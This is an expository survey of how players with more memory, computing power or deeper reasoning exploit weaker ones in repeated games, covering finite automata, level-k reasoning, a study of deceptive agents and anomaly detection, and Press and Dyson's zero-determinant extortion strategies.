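One strategy for the seeker shows where 2^*k* comes from. The seeker fills its states with random lists of *k* guesses and tries them one after another, moving to the next list after a wrong guess. Each list has a 1/2^*k* chance of being entirely right. After *k* rounds, a hider with *k* states must have returned to an earlier state, so an entirely right list contains a loop. If the seeker has also guessed where the loop begins and ends, it can repeat that part and win every round from then on. If the number of lists exceeds 2^*k* by enough, at least one will almost certainly work. Neyman and Spencer's seeker tolerates a few wrong guesses per list, so it can predict the hider slightly imperfectly with slightly fewer than 2^*k* states.

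These results are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as *k* grows without limit, and they can be far off for a particular pair of players. For a hider with 20 states, 2^*k* is about a million, but the simple scheme above would need about 22 billion states to succeed more than 99% of the time. The length of the lists and the extra guesses about the loop stop mattering only when *k* is very large.

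The results also assume that the hider can't randomise its actions during play. Neyman considers the zero-sum problem trivial if automata can do this, since even a one-state hider can then be unpredictable to any opponent. He also reports a similar result that Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 for players who can recall a fixed number of past rounds. A player with longer recall than its opponent gains nothing in the limit unless its recall is exponentially longer.

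In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects is perfectly predictable, but it still gets at least 1 point per round no matter how much memory or computing power its opponent has. A more powerful opponent can gain only from a player that sometimes cooperates, and it then has to find out what makes that player cooperate.

### How long it takes to learn the target

Even an exploiter with enough states may not identify the target before the match ends. Neyman and Spencer don't determine how long their seeker takes, but they cite a result for a seeker with unlimited memory, which can predict nearly every move if the match is much longer than *k* log *k* rounds. Neyman has conjectured that a seeker with unlimited memory has no advantage if the match is much shorter than that.

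Learning can take far longer in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton with *n* states that defects until the other player makes one particular sequence of *n* − 1 moves. It then cooperates for as long as the other player defects, which earns the other player 5 per round. If the other player cooperates, the automaton goes back to defecting until the sequence is repeated.

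With 21 states, the secret sequence has 20 moves, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. A player can complete at most one new 20-move sequence per round, so any search method can leave the right one untried after a million rounds. The target defects in every round until the player completes the right sequence, so the player can't tell how close it has come.

The search also loses many points. A player that tries every sequence has to cooperate about half the time, and each cooperation earns 0 instead of 1. In the worst case, the player loses about 524,000 points compared with constant defection. It then gains 4 extra points a round, so it needs about 131,000 more rounds to make up the loss. If the target always defects, the player never makes up the loss, and it can't tell in advance whether it faces such a target.

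Fortnow and Whang show that in matching pennies, an efficient algorithm can learn to beat any deterministic automaton in a number of rounds polynomial in *n*. The seeker's best possible payoff is 1 in every round, wherever the hider hides. The hider therefore can't reward or punish the seeker's earlier moves, so the seeker can experiment without hurting its prospects. Each loss also shows the seeker that its prediction was wrong.

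Their algorithm makes the seeker repeatedly play a fixed test sequence and note the hider's replies, which help to identify the hider's current state. For each pattern of replies, the algorithm builds up a list of moves that win from there. If a list that used to win loses, two different states must have produced the same replies, and the algorithm lengthens the test sequence to distinguish them. With 21 states there are 210 pairs to distinguish, so it lengthens the sequence at most 210 times. Once a winning list reaches 504 moves, it must contain a loop, which the seeker repeats forever. The seeker doesn't need to know how many states the hider has, because it can start by assuming two and double the number whenever it runs into a contradiction.

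Experimenting in the prisoner's dilemma can also permanently lower a learner's payoff, since an automaton needs only two states to defect forever after a single defection. Fortnow and Whang call such strategies "vengeful" and, because of them, require only that a learner eventually do as well as possible given the moves it has already made. A single algorithm can meet this weaker standard against every finite automaton, though it may take exponentially many rounds.

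Against more powerful targets, even this isn't possible. Fortnow and Whang construct an efficiently computable strategy for the prisoner's dilemma against which no computable strategy can average more than 2.5 in the long run, although an uncomputable one can get 4. (In their version of the game, defecting against a cooperator earns 4, not 5.) The target repeatedly tests whether some program would have produced the other player's moves, and defects for a long time when it finds one. In matching pennies, by contrast, a seeker can go through a list of all efficiently computable strategies, assuming that the hider is using the first one and moving to the next whenever the seeker loses a round. It reaches the right strategy after finitely many losses and wins from then on.

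### Planning against short memories and fixed habits

An exploiter that knows what kind of rule the target follows can do much better than these worst cases. *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games* (Munoz de Cote and Jennings, 2010) describes a method by Banerjee and Peng for playing against opponents that remember the planner's last *M* actions and play a best response to their frequencies. Those *M* actions determine what the opponent does next, so the planner can treat them as the opponent's state and search for the best repeating sequence of actions. This is a Markov decision process, a problem in which each action earns a payoff and affects the next state, and standard algorithms can solve it.

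A hide-and-seek player can exploit a seeker who always looks in the place the hider used most in the last three rounds. If the hider repeats left, left, right, right, the seeker always looks in the wrong place. Munoz de Cote and Jennings give a similar example with an opponent that remembers two actions. Equilibrium play earns the other player an average of 2/7, but repeating a pattern of three moves earns 2 in every round, the highest payoff in the game.

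The number of states doubles with every extra action the opponent remembers, so a memory of 30 actions has more than a billion states. Chakraborty, Agmon and Stone (2013), in *Targeted Opponent Modeling of Memory-Bounded Agents*, reduce this number by describing the history with a few features. For example, if a player's next move depends only on how often the other has defected in the last ten rounds, a model needs 11 cases instead of the roughly one million possible ten-round histories. The method works well only if the modeller's initial set of features includes the right ones. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, longer memory alone doesn't help a player against a memory-one strategy.

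Munoz de Cote and Jennings then consider fictitious play, in which the opponent has unlimited memory but always chooses by counting past actions. Such an opponent can have infinitely many different histories, so the planner can't list them all. But in a game with two actions, the opponent's choice depends only on whether the frequency of one action is above or below a threshold. At the threshold the opponent is indifferent, and Munoz de Cote and Jennings assume it chooses at random. Their planner keeps the frequency close to the threshold and profits from the opponent's switches.

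In hide-and-seek, a seeker using fictitious play looks on the side where the hider has hidden more than half the time. When the counts for the two sides are equal, the seeker guesses, so the hider can choose either side and has an expected payoff of zero. The counts then differ by one, so the hider knows where the seeker will look. It goes to the other side, earns 1 and makes the counts equal again. The hider averages 0.5 a round for as long as the seeker plays this way. More experience doesn't help the seeker, because the hider really does use each side half the time. Munoz de Cote and Jennings state that their planner never does worse than the Nash equilibrium in games with two players and two actions each. Like other plans of this kind, it depends on a correct model of the opponent.

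### When the weaker player commits first

The ability to learn and adapt can be a weakness. Gilboa and Samet's *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989) studies a player with unlimited computing power against a player who must use a connected automaton, which can get from any of its states to any other. No early mistake is permanent against such an automaton, so the stronger player can safely experiment. Gilboa and Samet prove that the stronger player has a dominant strategy, which does at least as well in the long run as any other against every connected automaton. In effect, the stronger player learns which automaton it faces and then plays the best response.

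If the stronger player will adapt to any automaton, the weaker player can choose one for which the stronger player's best response gives the weaker player a high payoff. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail".

One ten-state automaton alternates between cooperating and defecting as long as the other player always cooperates. If the other player ever defects, the automaton defects for the next eight rounds, whatever the other player does, and then starts again with cooperation. A player who always cooperates with it earns 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5. The best alternative is to defect when the automaton cooperates and keep defecting for the next eight rounds. That earns 5 points and then 1 point in each of the eight rounds, an average of 1.44. The stronger player therefore does best by always cooperating, which gives the automaton 3 and 5 in turn, an average of 4. Tit-for-two-tats and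 its exploiter split the payoffs the same way, but here the player who adapts to the other's automaton gets the smaller share.

Seven rounds of defection would not be quite enough, because the stronger player could then defect and earn 12 points over eight rounds, which also averages 1.5 per round. With longer punishments, the weaker player could demand more. If it defects in a share *p* of the rounds, the stronger player averages 3(1 − *p*) points per round and the weaker player averages 3 + 2*p*. The stronger player can always get its security level of 1 by defecting, so *p* must stay below two-thirds and the weaker player's average below 4.33.

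The threat works because the weaker player can't reconsider. After the other player defects, the automaton punishes for eight rounds, earning at most 1 a round if the other keeps defecting. A flexible player would be tempted to stop early. But the inflexibility is risky, because if two of these automata meet, they cooperate once and then defect for nine rounds, averaging 1.2 a round each.

The stronger player could also refuse to adapt and lose little. By always defecting, it gets 1.44 instead of 1.5, while the automaton's payoff falls from 4 to 0.89, less than the weaker player could have secured by always defecting. If the stronger player could commit to refusing before the weaker player chose an automaton, the weaker player would have no reason to choose this one. Adapting is dominant only once the automaton is fixed, so the result depends heavily on who can commit first. The result also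 requires a game in which the players can gain from cooperating. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* also shows that in a zero-sum game, the stronger player can drive any finite automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level.

### How limits can sustain cooperation

Limits on memory can also make both players better off. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players without such limits who know which round is the last always defect, because they reason backward from that round. An automaton can recognise the last round only by using its states to count rounds, so two automata with too few states to count that far can cooperate.

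If one player uses tit-for-tat in a 200-round match, an opponent with 200 states can cooperate 199 times and then defect, which earns 602 points instead of 600. An opponent with 100 states can't count to 200, but it can defect in round 100, use tit-for-tat's reply as a signal to count through nearly the same states again, and then defect in the last round. The extra defection loses it 1 point and the last one gains 2, so it earns 601. With 99 states or fewer, it would need at least two extra defections to time the last one correctly, which would cancel the gain. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium if neither can have more than 99 states, and each earns 600, while players with unlimited states would each earn 200.

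Neyman proved a much more general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Let *T* be the number of rounds and *c* any positive whole number. If *T* is large enough and both players' numbers of states lie between *T*^(1/*c*) and *T*^*c*, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/*c* of the payoff for mutual cooperation. The players can have far more states than there are rounds and still cooperate almost all the time. An equilibrium can achieve this by prescribing a pattern of cooperative play so complicated that following it uses up the states a player would need to count the rounds.

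A later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, extends the result to other two-player games and shows that it holds as long as at least one of the two size limits grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. But if both automata have exponentially many states, they can carry out any strategy for the whole match, and Neyman shows that the equilibrium payoffs are then the same as for unlimited players. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players again defect in every round.

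The analysis so far assumes that players have a fixed size limit and don't mind how many states they use within it. Rubinstein, whose work Ben-Porath describes, instead assumed that players also want to keep their automata simple. Two tit-for-tat players are then no longer in equilibrium, even in a game without a last round. While both cooperate, neither uses the state in which it defects, so either could drop that state and always cooperate for the same payoff. But this would remove the threat that sustains cooperation, and the other player could then gain by always defecting.

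### Equal and unequal computing power

Even if a small difference in computing power is useless for prediction, it can affect whether two players are able to reach an equilibrium. Li and Deng (2025) show this effect on equilibrium for one model in *Will AI Trade?*. Each player commits in advance to a sequence of actions that eventually repeats. The length of the repeating part represents the player's computing power, and players must use exactly the length they have. Li and Deng let both lengths grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. They prove that the players can then reach a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game with finitely many actions if and only if the lengths are always different from some point on. Equilibrium here means that the most either player could gain by switching to another sequence tends to zero.

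In matching pennies, suppose the player who wins when the coins match repeats heads, tails and the other repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, each place in one pattern meets each place in the other exactly once, as if the players were choosing independently at random. Li and Deng give the winner of a round 1 point and the loser 0, so both average 1/2. The first player could raise its average to 2/3 by always playing tails, a gain of 1/6, and longer patterns can make such gains as small as desired. But if both patterns have the same length, one player must be winning at most half the rounds, and it could gain at least 1/2 by switching to a pattern of that length that wins every round. Players with patterns of equal length therefore never approach an equilibrium.

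Li and Deng then allow players to use less power than they have. Matching pennies then has no equilibrium, whatever the players' maximum pattern lengths. The player with the longer pattern can shorten it to match the other's and win every round, so it will keep its current pattern only if it already wins nearly every round. But in that case the other player can reverse all its choices and win nearly every round. One of them can always gain at least 1/3 by changing its pattern.

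Li and Deng use "trade" in the paper's title to mean a failure to reach equilibrium, which they interpret as continual strategic adjustment. This is a loose use of the word, since the model has no goods, prices or private information. The lack of equilibrium in matching pennies also comes from making each player commit to a single sequence. Ben-Porath points out that zero-sum games typically have no equilibrium if players can't randomise. In his model, players can choose their automata at random, and an equilibrium exists when the automata are of equal size.

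The players in Li and Deng's model also can't react to each other, so the model is not very useful for studying steering. In the prisoner's dilemma, both would defect, because players following fixed sequences can't reward cooperation or punish defection.

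## Deceiving an agent that reasons less deeply about others

An agent with a good memory and plenty of computing power can still be predictable if its reasoning about others stops too early. A goalkeeper who notices that a striker usually shoots left will dive left. A striker who expects this will shoot right, and a goalkeeper who expects that will dive right. Each extra step beats the one before it, but only if the other player stops where expected.

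### Levels of reasoning

Economists model this as level-*k* reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule and doesn't consider what the other player thinks. A level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays a best response to level 1, and so on. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, illustrate such a chain with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose both players have mostly played paper so far, and a level-0 player expects the other to continue:

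| Level | Expects | Plays | Against level 0 | Against level 1 | Against level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paper | Scissors | Ties | Loses | Wins |
| 1 | Scissors | Rock | Wins | Ties | Loses |
| 2 | Rock | Paper | Loses | Wins | Ties |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | Ties | Loses | Wins |

A level-2 player chooses the move that beats a level-1 player, so it loses to a level-0 player as surely as a level-0 player loses to a level-1 player. A level-3 player reasons through three steps and arrives at the same move as a level-0 player.

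A player can also lose points in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by reasoning too many levels above its opponent. In a 200-round match where level 0 plays tit-for-tat, a level-1 player defects only in the last round. A level-2 player starts defecting in round 199, a level-3 player in round 198, and so on. Against tit-for-tat, level 1 earns 602 points, level 2 earns 600, and each further level earns 2 points less. A level-200 player defects from the start, as players with unlimited reasoning would, and earns 204.

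Players are less prone to this mistake in the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, because each player responds to a mixture of all the levels below its own. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a level-2 player in this model plays paper only if it thinks the chance of facing a level-1 player is at least two-thirds. Otherwise it plays rock, as a level-1 player does.

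An agent's depth of mentalising sets the highest level it can play, but it can also play at lower levels. The simulated agents of de Weerd and colleagues choose a level by making a separate prediction for each one they can represent and tracking their confidence in it. That confidence moves a fixed fraction of the way towards one after a correct prediction and towards zero after a wrong one. However, confidence in a higher level rises only if no lower level made the same correct prediction. Agents several levels deeper than their opponents did about as well as agents one level deeper, presumably because they learned which level to play. The losses in the table therefore come from misjudging the target, not from great depth itself.

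### How an agent computes nested beliefs

In longer games, an agent has to revise its view of the other player as it sees more moves. Planning researchers start from the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the true state of the world. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these after every observation, and chooses actions by looking ahead. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended this to interactive problems, in which the unknown state also includes the other agent's type, meaning what it wants, what it can sense and what it believes. Those beliefs can be about the first agent, whose own type includes beliefs, so the description could go on forever unless the modeller cuts it off at some point.

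*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) defines its agents in levels, starting with the simplest. The simplest agents don't model other agents and react to the last move according to their own payoffs. A shallow agent assumes that it faces one of these, and revises the probability of each possible type by Bayes' rule after every move. It then chooses its own move by searching through possible futures, weighting each type by its new probability. A deeper agent simulates this whole procedure when it plans. For every move it might make, it works out how the shallow agent's beliefs would change, what the shallow agent would do next, and what payoff would result. An agent with 11 possible moves in each of 12 rounds has about three trillion possible sequences of moves, so the deeper agents in this study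 sample only some of the possible futures.

An agent with *k* levels of nesting can't include a deeper agent in its list of possible opponent types. To represent an opponent one level above itself, it would have to represent that opponent's model of an agent with *k* levels, which means representing itself in full, including the list. Since the deeper opponent's true type is missing from the list, the shallow agent explains everything that opponent does as the behaviour of one of the simpler types it knows.

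This limits what the agent can explain, but it may still learn from experience how to respond to certain patterns of behaviour. Learning takes time, and a deceiver can benefit in the meantime.

### Imitating a type the target knows

Alon and colleagues show how this works in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

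The shallow receiver knows three types of sender, none of which models the receiver. One makes offers at random. The other two are greedy and value only what they keep above a threshold, 10% of the money for one and 50% for the other. A greedy sender opens with an offer near zero and raises it after a rejection. Against a greedy sender, the receiver does best to keep rejecting until the offers stop rising or too few rounds remain to make another rejection worthwhile. A random sender's offers don't depend on rejections, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.

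The deeper sender is also greedy, but it can simulate the receiver, and it finds that a receiver who thinks the offers are random will stop bargaining. It therefore opens with a fairly high offer. If a greedy sender would open that way once in 200 games and a random sender once in 11, this one offer multiplies the receiver's odds that the sender is random by about 18. Once the receiver holds this false belief, the sender cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make a particular run of low offers as any other run of the same length, so the receiver still considers a random sender possible and continues to accept.

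The sender loses money on the first offer but recovers it in later rounds. Throughout the game, the receiver thought the sender was most likely to be the random type. On average, the sender with the 10% threshold kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and the sender with the 50% threshold kept 70% more. Alon and colleagues call a strategy deceptive if it meets three conditions: it earns the deceiver at least as much as any other strategy, it makes the target consider some false type at least as likely as the true one, and it leaves the target with less than it expected. They had earlier found similar behaviour in a simulated market, where buyers faked interest in an item they didn't want so that the seller would lower the price of the item they wanted.

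The trick also works in a zero-sum game with two possible payoff tables. The row player knows which table is in use, but the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves, because neither sees any payoffs until the end. In each table, the column player loses 4 points every round it picks one of the columns, whatever the row player does. It loses nothing with a second column, and gains or loses 2 points with the third, depending on the row. The column where it loses 4 points in one table is the column where it loses nothing in the other.

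A row player who doesn't model the column player treats its choices as random and picks the row with the higher average payoff, 2 points rather than 2/3. That row differs between the two tables, so the choice reveals which table is in use, and a shallow column player responds with the column where it loses nothing. A deeper row player opens with the row that suits the other table, so the column player infers the wrong table and picks the column where it loses 4 points. The average gap between the players' payoffs was 7 points, out of a possible 8.

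A column player one level deeper than this row player recognises the bluff, picks the third column and gains 2 points each time. Like the shallow column player before it, the row player can't represent an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does. It treats the column player's moves as random mistakes, so it keeps bluffing and is exploited in turn.

In these simulations, the deceiver knows the receiver's method exactly, including how randomly it chooses. The receiver also considers only three types of agent. If it considered a fourth type that opens high and then makes low offers, it could recognise the pattern without reasoning more deeply, though the deceiver could then look for a different disguise.

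### Noticing deception without understanding it

A target may notice that something is wrong even if it can't work out what the other agent is doing. Alon and colleagues compare the deceiver to a parasite that looks enough like an ant to get into the colony but feasts when an ant would be working. Their defence, the ℵ-mechanism (pronounced "aleph"), tests every type on the target's list in two ways.

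The first test checks whether the other agent's moves are typical of the type. If the type acts independently in each round, the agent compares how often each move has occurred with how often the type would be expected to make it. If the type reacts to earlier moves, the agent simulates many games against it and compresses each simulated sequence with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress much better than varied ones. If the real sequence compresses much better or worse than the simulated ones, the type fails the test.

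The second test compares the agent's total reward with what it earns in simulated games against that type. A random sender offers half the money on average, so a receiver who accepts everything expects about 6 units over 12 rounds. If the receiver has only 2, the sender is very unlikely to be random. To profit from its disguise, a deceiver has to leave the target with less than the imitated type would have, and this test checks directly for that shortfall.

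The agent rules out any type that fails either test for the rest of the game. When no types are left, it concludes that it faces someone it can't model and stops using its beliefs to choose its moves. Instead, it picks the row with the best worst-case payoff in the zero-sum game and rejects every further offer in the ultimatum game. This resembles the punishing automaton in Gilboa and Samet's model, since the threat can influence a stronger opponent only because the weaker player won't reconsider.

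The deeper sender can also simulate the detector. It still pretended to be random, but it had to give up more to do so, because it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total within the expected range. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. In the zero-sum game, the bluffing row player noticed that the column player's moves didn't fit any type it knew and switched to the safe row, which is also the honest one. The deeper column player's best move was then to pick the free column, and both players got zero.

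A smaller gap between the players' rewards always means a better result for the losing player in a zero-sum game, but in the ultimatum game it can also mean that both get less. The defence made deception less profitable, but some settings also cut the receiver's own reward by more than half compared with having no defence, because even a deceived receiver gets something from each low offer it accepts. The sender with the 50% threshold took part only when the detector was lenient, since a strict one would have forced it to make offers that lost it money.

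### When the detector is wrong

Alon and colleagues also tested the receiver against a truly random sender, using five settings for each of the two tests. With strict settings, the detector often flagged the offers as not random enough. The receiver then rejected everything, including generous offers, and its average reward fell. Punishing this sender achieves nothing, because it doesn't respond to rejections. The settings that worked best against one deceiver weren't the best against the other or against the honest sender.

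Because exclusion is permanent, such errors accumulate. If an honest type had an independent 5% chance of failing in each round, it would fail at least once in 12 rounds 46% of the time. The real tests aren't independent, since each uses the whole history, but a detector that runs many times still needs a much lower error rate per test than one that runs once. In its basic form, the reward test also fails a type when the agent earns more than expected, so an unusually generous partner could trigger it.

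False alarms can also come from an ordinary mistake in the agent's model of the other player. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive detector could produce something like paranoia in people, even if they don't attribute elaborate plots to others, but offer no patient data for this. They also suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, so that the agent could respond more mildly to weak evidence. For example, a receiver could reject one offer as a warning, which would give a greedy sender a reason to improve its next offer before the receiver gave up on it completely.

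### Diminishing returns to depth

De Weerd and colleagues measured the value of each extra level by having simulated agents play four zero-sum games. The first three were rock-paper-scissors, a five-move version in which each move loses to exactly one other, and a five-move version in which each move loses to two. In the fourth, limited bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5. Both players play one token per round, and the higher token wins. Players can use each token only once, so playing a high token early leaves a player weaker later.

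Zero-order agents only learn from the opponent's past moves. A first-order agent can also model its opponent as a zero-order agent, and so on up to the fourth order. First-order agents clearly beat zero-order agents in most conditions, and second-order agents usually beat first-order agents by a somewhat smaller margin. Third-order agents beat second-order agents only narrowly. In three of the games, fourth-order agents generally beat third-order agents only if they also learned faster. In limited bidding, even faster learning didn't reliably help.

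The gains from higher orders also shrank in the games with five moves, so they do not seem to shrink just because rock-paper-scissors allows only three different predictions. De Weerd and Verheij's *The Advantage of Higher-Order Theory of Mind* attributes the pattern to how the second-order opponent learns. Both agents start with zero-order play, notice that their first-order predictions are correct, and move up to first-order play. They then move up to second-order play for the same reason. Now none of the second-order agent's predictions work, so it loses confidence in them and returns to zero-order play. The third-order agent tries to take advantage by moving down to first-order play, but its opponent recognises this and moves up again. The second-order agent is hard to predict because its confusion makes it keep changing strategy.

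Agents that reason more deeply also need more memory, which might have been the source of their advantage. De Weerd and Verheij tested this in limited bidding by giving a zero-order agent extra memory, so that it could consider its own last move in the same situation. It needed about as much memory as a second-order agent, but scored an average of −0.20 against one, on a scale from −3 to 3. They note that 50 games may have been too few for it to use the extra memory. In rock-paper-scissors, however, De Weerd and colleagues report that remembering more of the opponent's past moves seemed to help more than modelling its mind. Deeper reasoning may therefore be most useful in games with many different situations, where an agent rarely sees the same one often enough to learn it separately.

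The deeper agent's advantage also depends on the target being predictable. In the game where each move loses to two others, an agent may have two equally good replies, which made the deeper agents less successful. Choosing at random guarantees an average score of zero in this game, as in hide-and-seek. The agents always pick the move that looks best, and de Weerd and colleagues suggest a shallow agent could protect itself by sometimes picking another.

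People seem to reason only a few levels deep about others. In an experiment that de Weerd and colleagues cite, people searching for an object in one of four boxes tended to avoid the most conspicuous box, apparently expecting the hider to think it too obvious. According to de Weerd and Verheij, children under about six can't correctly apply second-order reasoning, and even adults find it difficult.

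### Why deep reasoners haven't displaced shallow ones

The influential Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that social intelligence evolved because it helps individuals deceive and manipulate their rivals. The simulations fit this idea for the first two orders of reasoning about others, but a third order adds so little benefit that natural selection might not favour it if it required even modestly more brain tissue or time.

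Dale Stahl argued in 1993 that a player who inherits the right action earns as much as one who works it out, and more if the effort of working it out reduces earnings. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, for example, a player that always defects needs no model of the other player. De Weerd and colleagues expect little benefit from modelling others in games that have an equilibrium in which no player randomises. This argument assumes that the same action stays right. In hide-and-seek, the right action changes because any fixed hiding place becomes a bad one as soon as the seekers learn it.

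In 2012, Erik Mohlin studied the evolution of level-*k* types and found that lower types can coexist with higher ones. The rock-paper-scissors table shows how this can happen. If almost everyone plays at level 2, a few level-0 players will win every round against them and spread. Level-1 players can then beat the level-0 players, and level-2 players can beat the level-1 players, so no level takes over permanently.

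This result depends on the game. In the 200-round prisoner's dilemma, a few players who start defecting one round earlier than everyone else earn 2 points more, while a few who start later earn 1 point less. Selection would therefore favour ever deeper reasoning until everyone defected in every round. The cycle in rock-paper-scissors also requires each player to always reason at the same level. A deep reasoner that could identify its opponent's level, as the agents in de Weerd and colleagues' simulations try to do, could beat level-0 players by moving down to level 1. Shallow players would then survive only if identifying them took too long or used too many resources.

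In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, Robalino and Robson (2016) ask why the ability to learn what others want evolved. They argue that it is useful when individuals keep encountering new situations, because they can apply what they have learned about another's preferences to games they haven't played before. With 20 possible outcomes, there are 190 pairs for which an individual might learn which outcome the other prefers, but 160,000 ways to fill in a two-by-two game. A player who learns by trial and error would have to learn each of those games separately. The ability remains advantageous overall even if it also brings a small disadvantage.

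Their argument depends on players continuing to meet new games. An earlier version, *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson, 2014), assumes that the set of games players might face keeps growing. If it stopped growing, trial-and-error learners would eventually have experience of every game, and even a small disadvantage to having theory of mind could then favour them. The theory also concerns only the step from reacting to others to knowing what they want. *Applying "Theory of Mind"* (Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson, 2017) compares this ability with simpler methods such as reinforcement learning. An advantage over such learners is a good reason to model other people's preferences, but it doesn't show that a third or fourth level of nested reasoning about others would be worthwhile.

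Explanations based on limited cognitive resources usually assume that deeper reasoning uses more of them. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues, however, that one sophisticated strategy that works across many interactions can use fewer resources overall than a separate simple strategy for each. An animal that plays only a few games can manage with a few fixed rules, but storing a rule for each of 160,000 games would take far more memory than storing 190 preferences and a general method for using them.

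## Imposing an unequal split on an opponent that only adapts

An agent can adapt without modelling anyone else's reasoning by making small changes to its own behaviour and keeping the ones that raise its payoff. Another player can exploit this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that the player can follow a fixed rule that earns it several points for every point the agent gains by improving its play. The player doesn't need to know the agent's strategy or remember anything beyond the last round.

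### Four probabilities and a chain of outcomes

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. The outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, where C is cooperation, D is defection and the player's own move comes first. Their probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄, respectively. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and win-stay/lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). A player also needs an opening move, but it usually doesn't affect the average payoffs in an endless match.

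Suppose one player, the strategist, uses the probabilities *p* and the target uses its own four, *q*₁ to *q*₄. If the strategist has just cooperated and the target has defected, the outcome is CD for the strategist and DC for the target, so the chance that both cooperate next is *p*₂ × *q*₃. Each of the four outcomes has four such products, one for each possible next outcome. Together, the 16 products define a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

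Over a long match, the share of rounds ending in each outcome normally approaches a fixed value. These values are *v*(CC), *v*(CD), *v*(DC) and *v*(DD), with the strategist's move first. The strategist averages 3*v*(CC) + 5*v*(DC) + *v*(DD) per round, and the target averages 3*v*(CC) + 5*v*(CD) + *v*(DD).

### A determinant that one player can set to zero

The shares depend on all eight probabilities in a complicated way, but Press and Dyson found a compact formula for the payoffs. It uses a determinant, which is a single number calculated from a square table of numbers. Here the last column can hold any four numbers *f*, one for each outcome:

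| Last outcome | Both players | Strategist only | Target only | Chosen numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | *p*₁*q*₁ − 1 | *p*₁ − 1 | *q*₁ − 1 | *f*₁ |
| CD | *p*₂*q*₃ | *p*₂ − 1 | *q*₃ | *f*₂ |
| DC | *p*₃*q*₂ | *p*₃ | *q*₂ − 1 | *f*₃ |
| DD | *p*₄*q*₄ | *p*₄ | *q*₄ | *f*₄ |

The determinant of this table is proportional to the long-run average of *f*. The strategist's average payoff is the determinant with its payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 in the last column, divided by the determinant with 1 in all four places of that column. The target's payoffs in the same order are 3, 5, 0 and 1.

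A determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another, and the strategist alone controls one column. Suppose it wants some combination of the two payoffs, such as its own payoff minus twice the target's, to average zero. It calculates that combination for each of the four outcomes and chooses its probabilities so that its column is a multiple of those values. The determinant, and therefore the average, is then zero whatever the target does. Press and Dyson call strategies that do this "zero-determinant strategies". Some combinations can't be enforced because all four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

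Simple counting leads to the same result. In a long match, a player switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. The strategist switches to defection with probability 1 − *p*₁ after CC and 1 − *p*₂ after CD, and back to cooperation with probability *p*₃ after DC and *p*₄ after DD. So in the long run

(1 − *p*₁)*v*(CC) + (1 − *p*₂)*v*(CD) = *p*₃*v*(DC) + *p*₄*v*(DD).

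The target can change the shares, but this equation still holds. The strategist picks the four coefficients and can choose them so that the equation constrains the payoffs.

One such choice fixes the target's payoff. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) gives the example (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent to an average of exactly 2. The strategist's own payoff still varies, averaging 3.67 against a constant cooperator but only 0.75 against a constant defector, which is below its security level of 1. By changing the four probabilities, a strategist can hold the target at any average from 1 to 3, but it can't fix its own average.

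Press found these strategies by accident, as he recalled in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. His search program kept crashing because it relied on the assumption that each player's strategy affects that player's own score. Press and Dyson suggest that a strategist could also use its control over the target's score to train the target. The strategist could make the score depend on any property of the target's last 1,000 moves, and so reward whatever behaviour it liked.

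### Extortion by a factor of three

An extortion strategy fixes the ratio between the two players' gains over 1, the payoff for mutual defection. For a factor of 3, the extortioner's gain minus three times the target's gain must average zero. The table works out the probabilities:

| Outcome, extortioner's move first | Extortioner's gain | Target's gain | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × target's | Divided by 26 | Probability of cooperating next |
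|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities in the first two rows are 1 higher than the numbers beside them, because the strategist's column contains *p*₁ − 1 and *p*₂ − 1. Any divisor of 13 or more would give valid probabilities and the same ratio, but with a larger divisor the extortioner changes its move less often.

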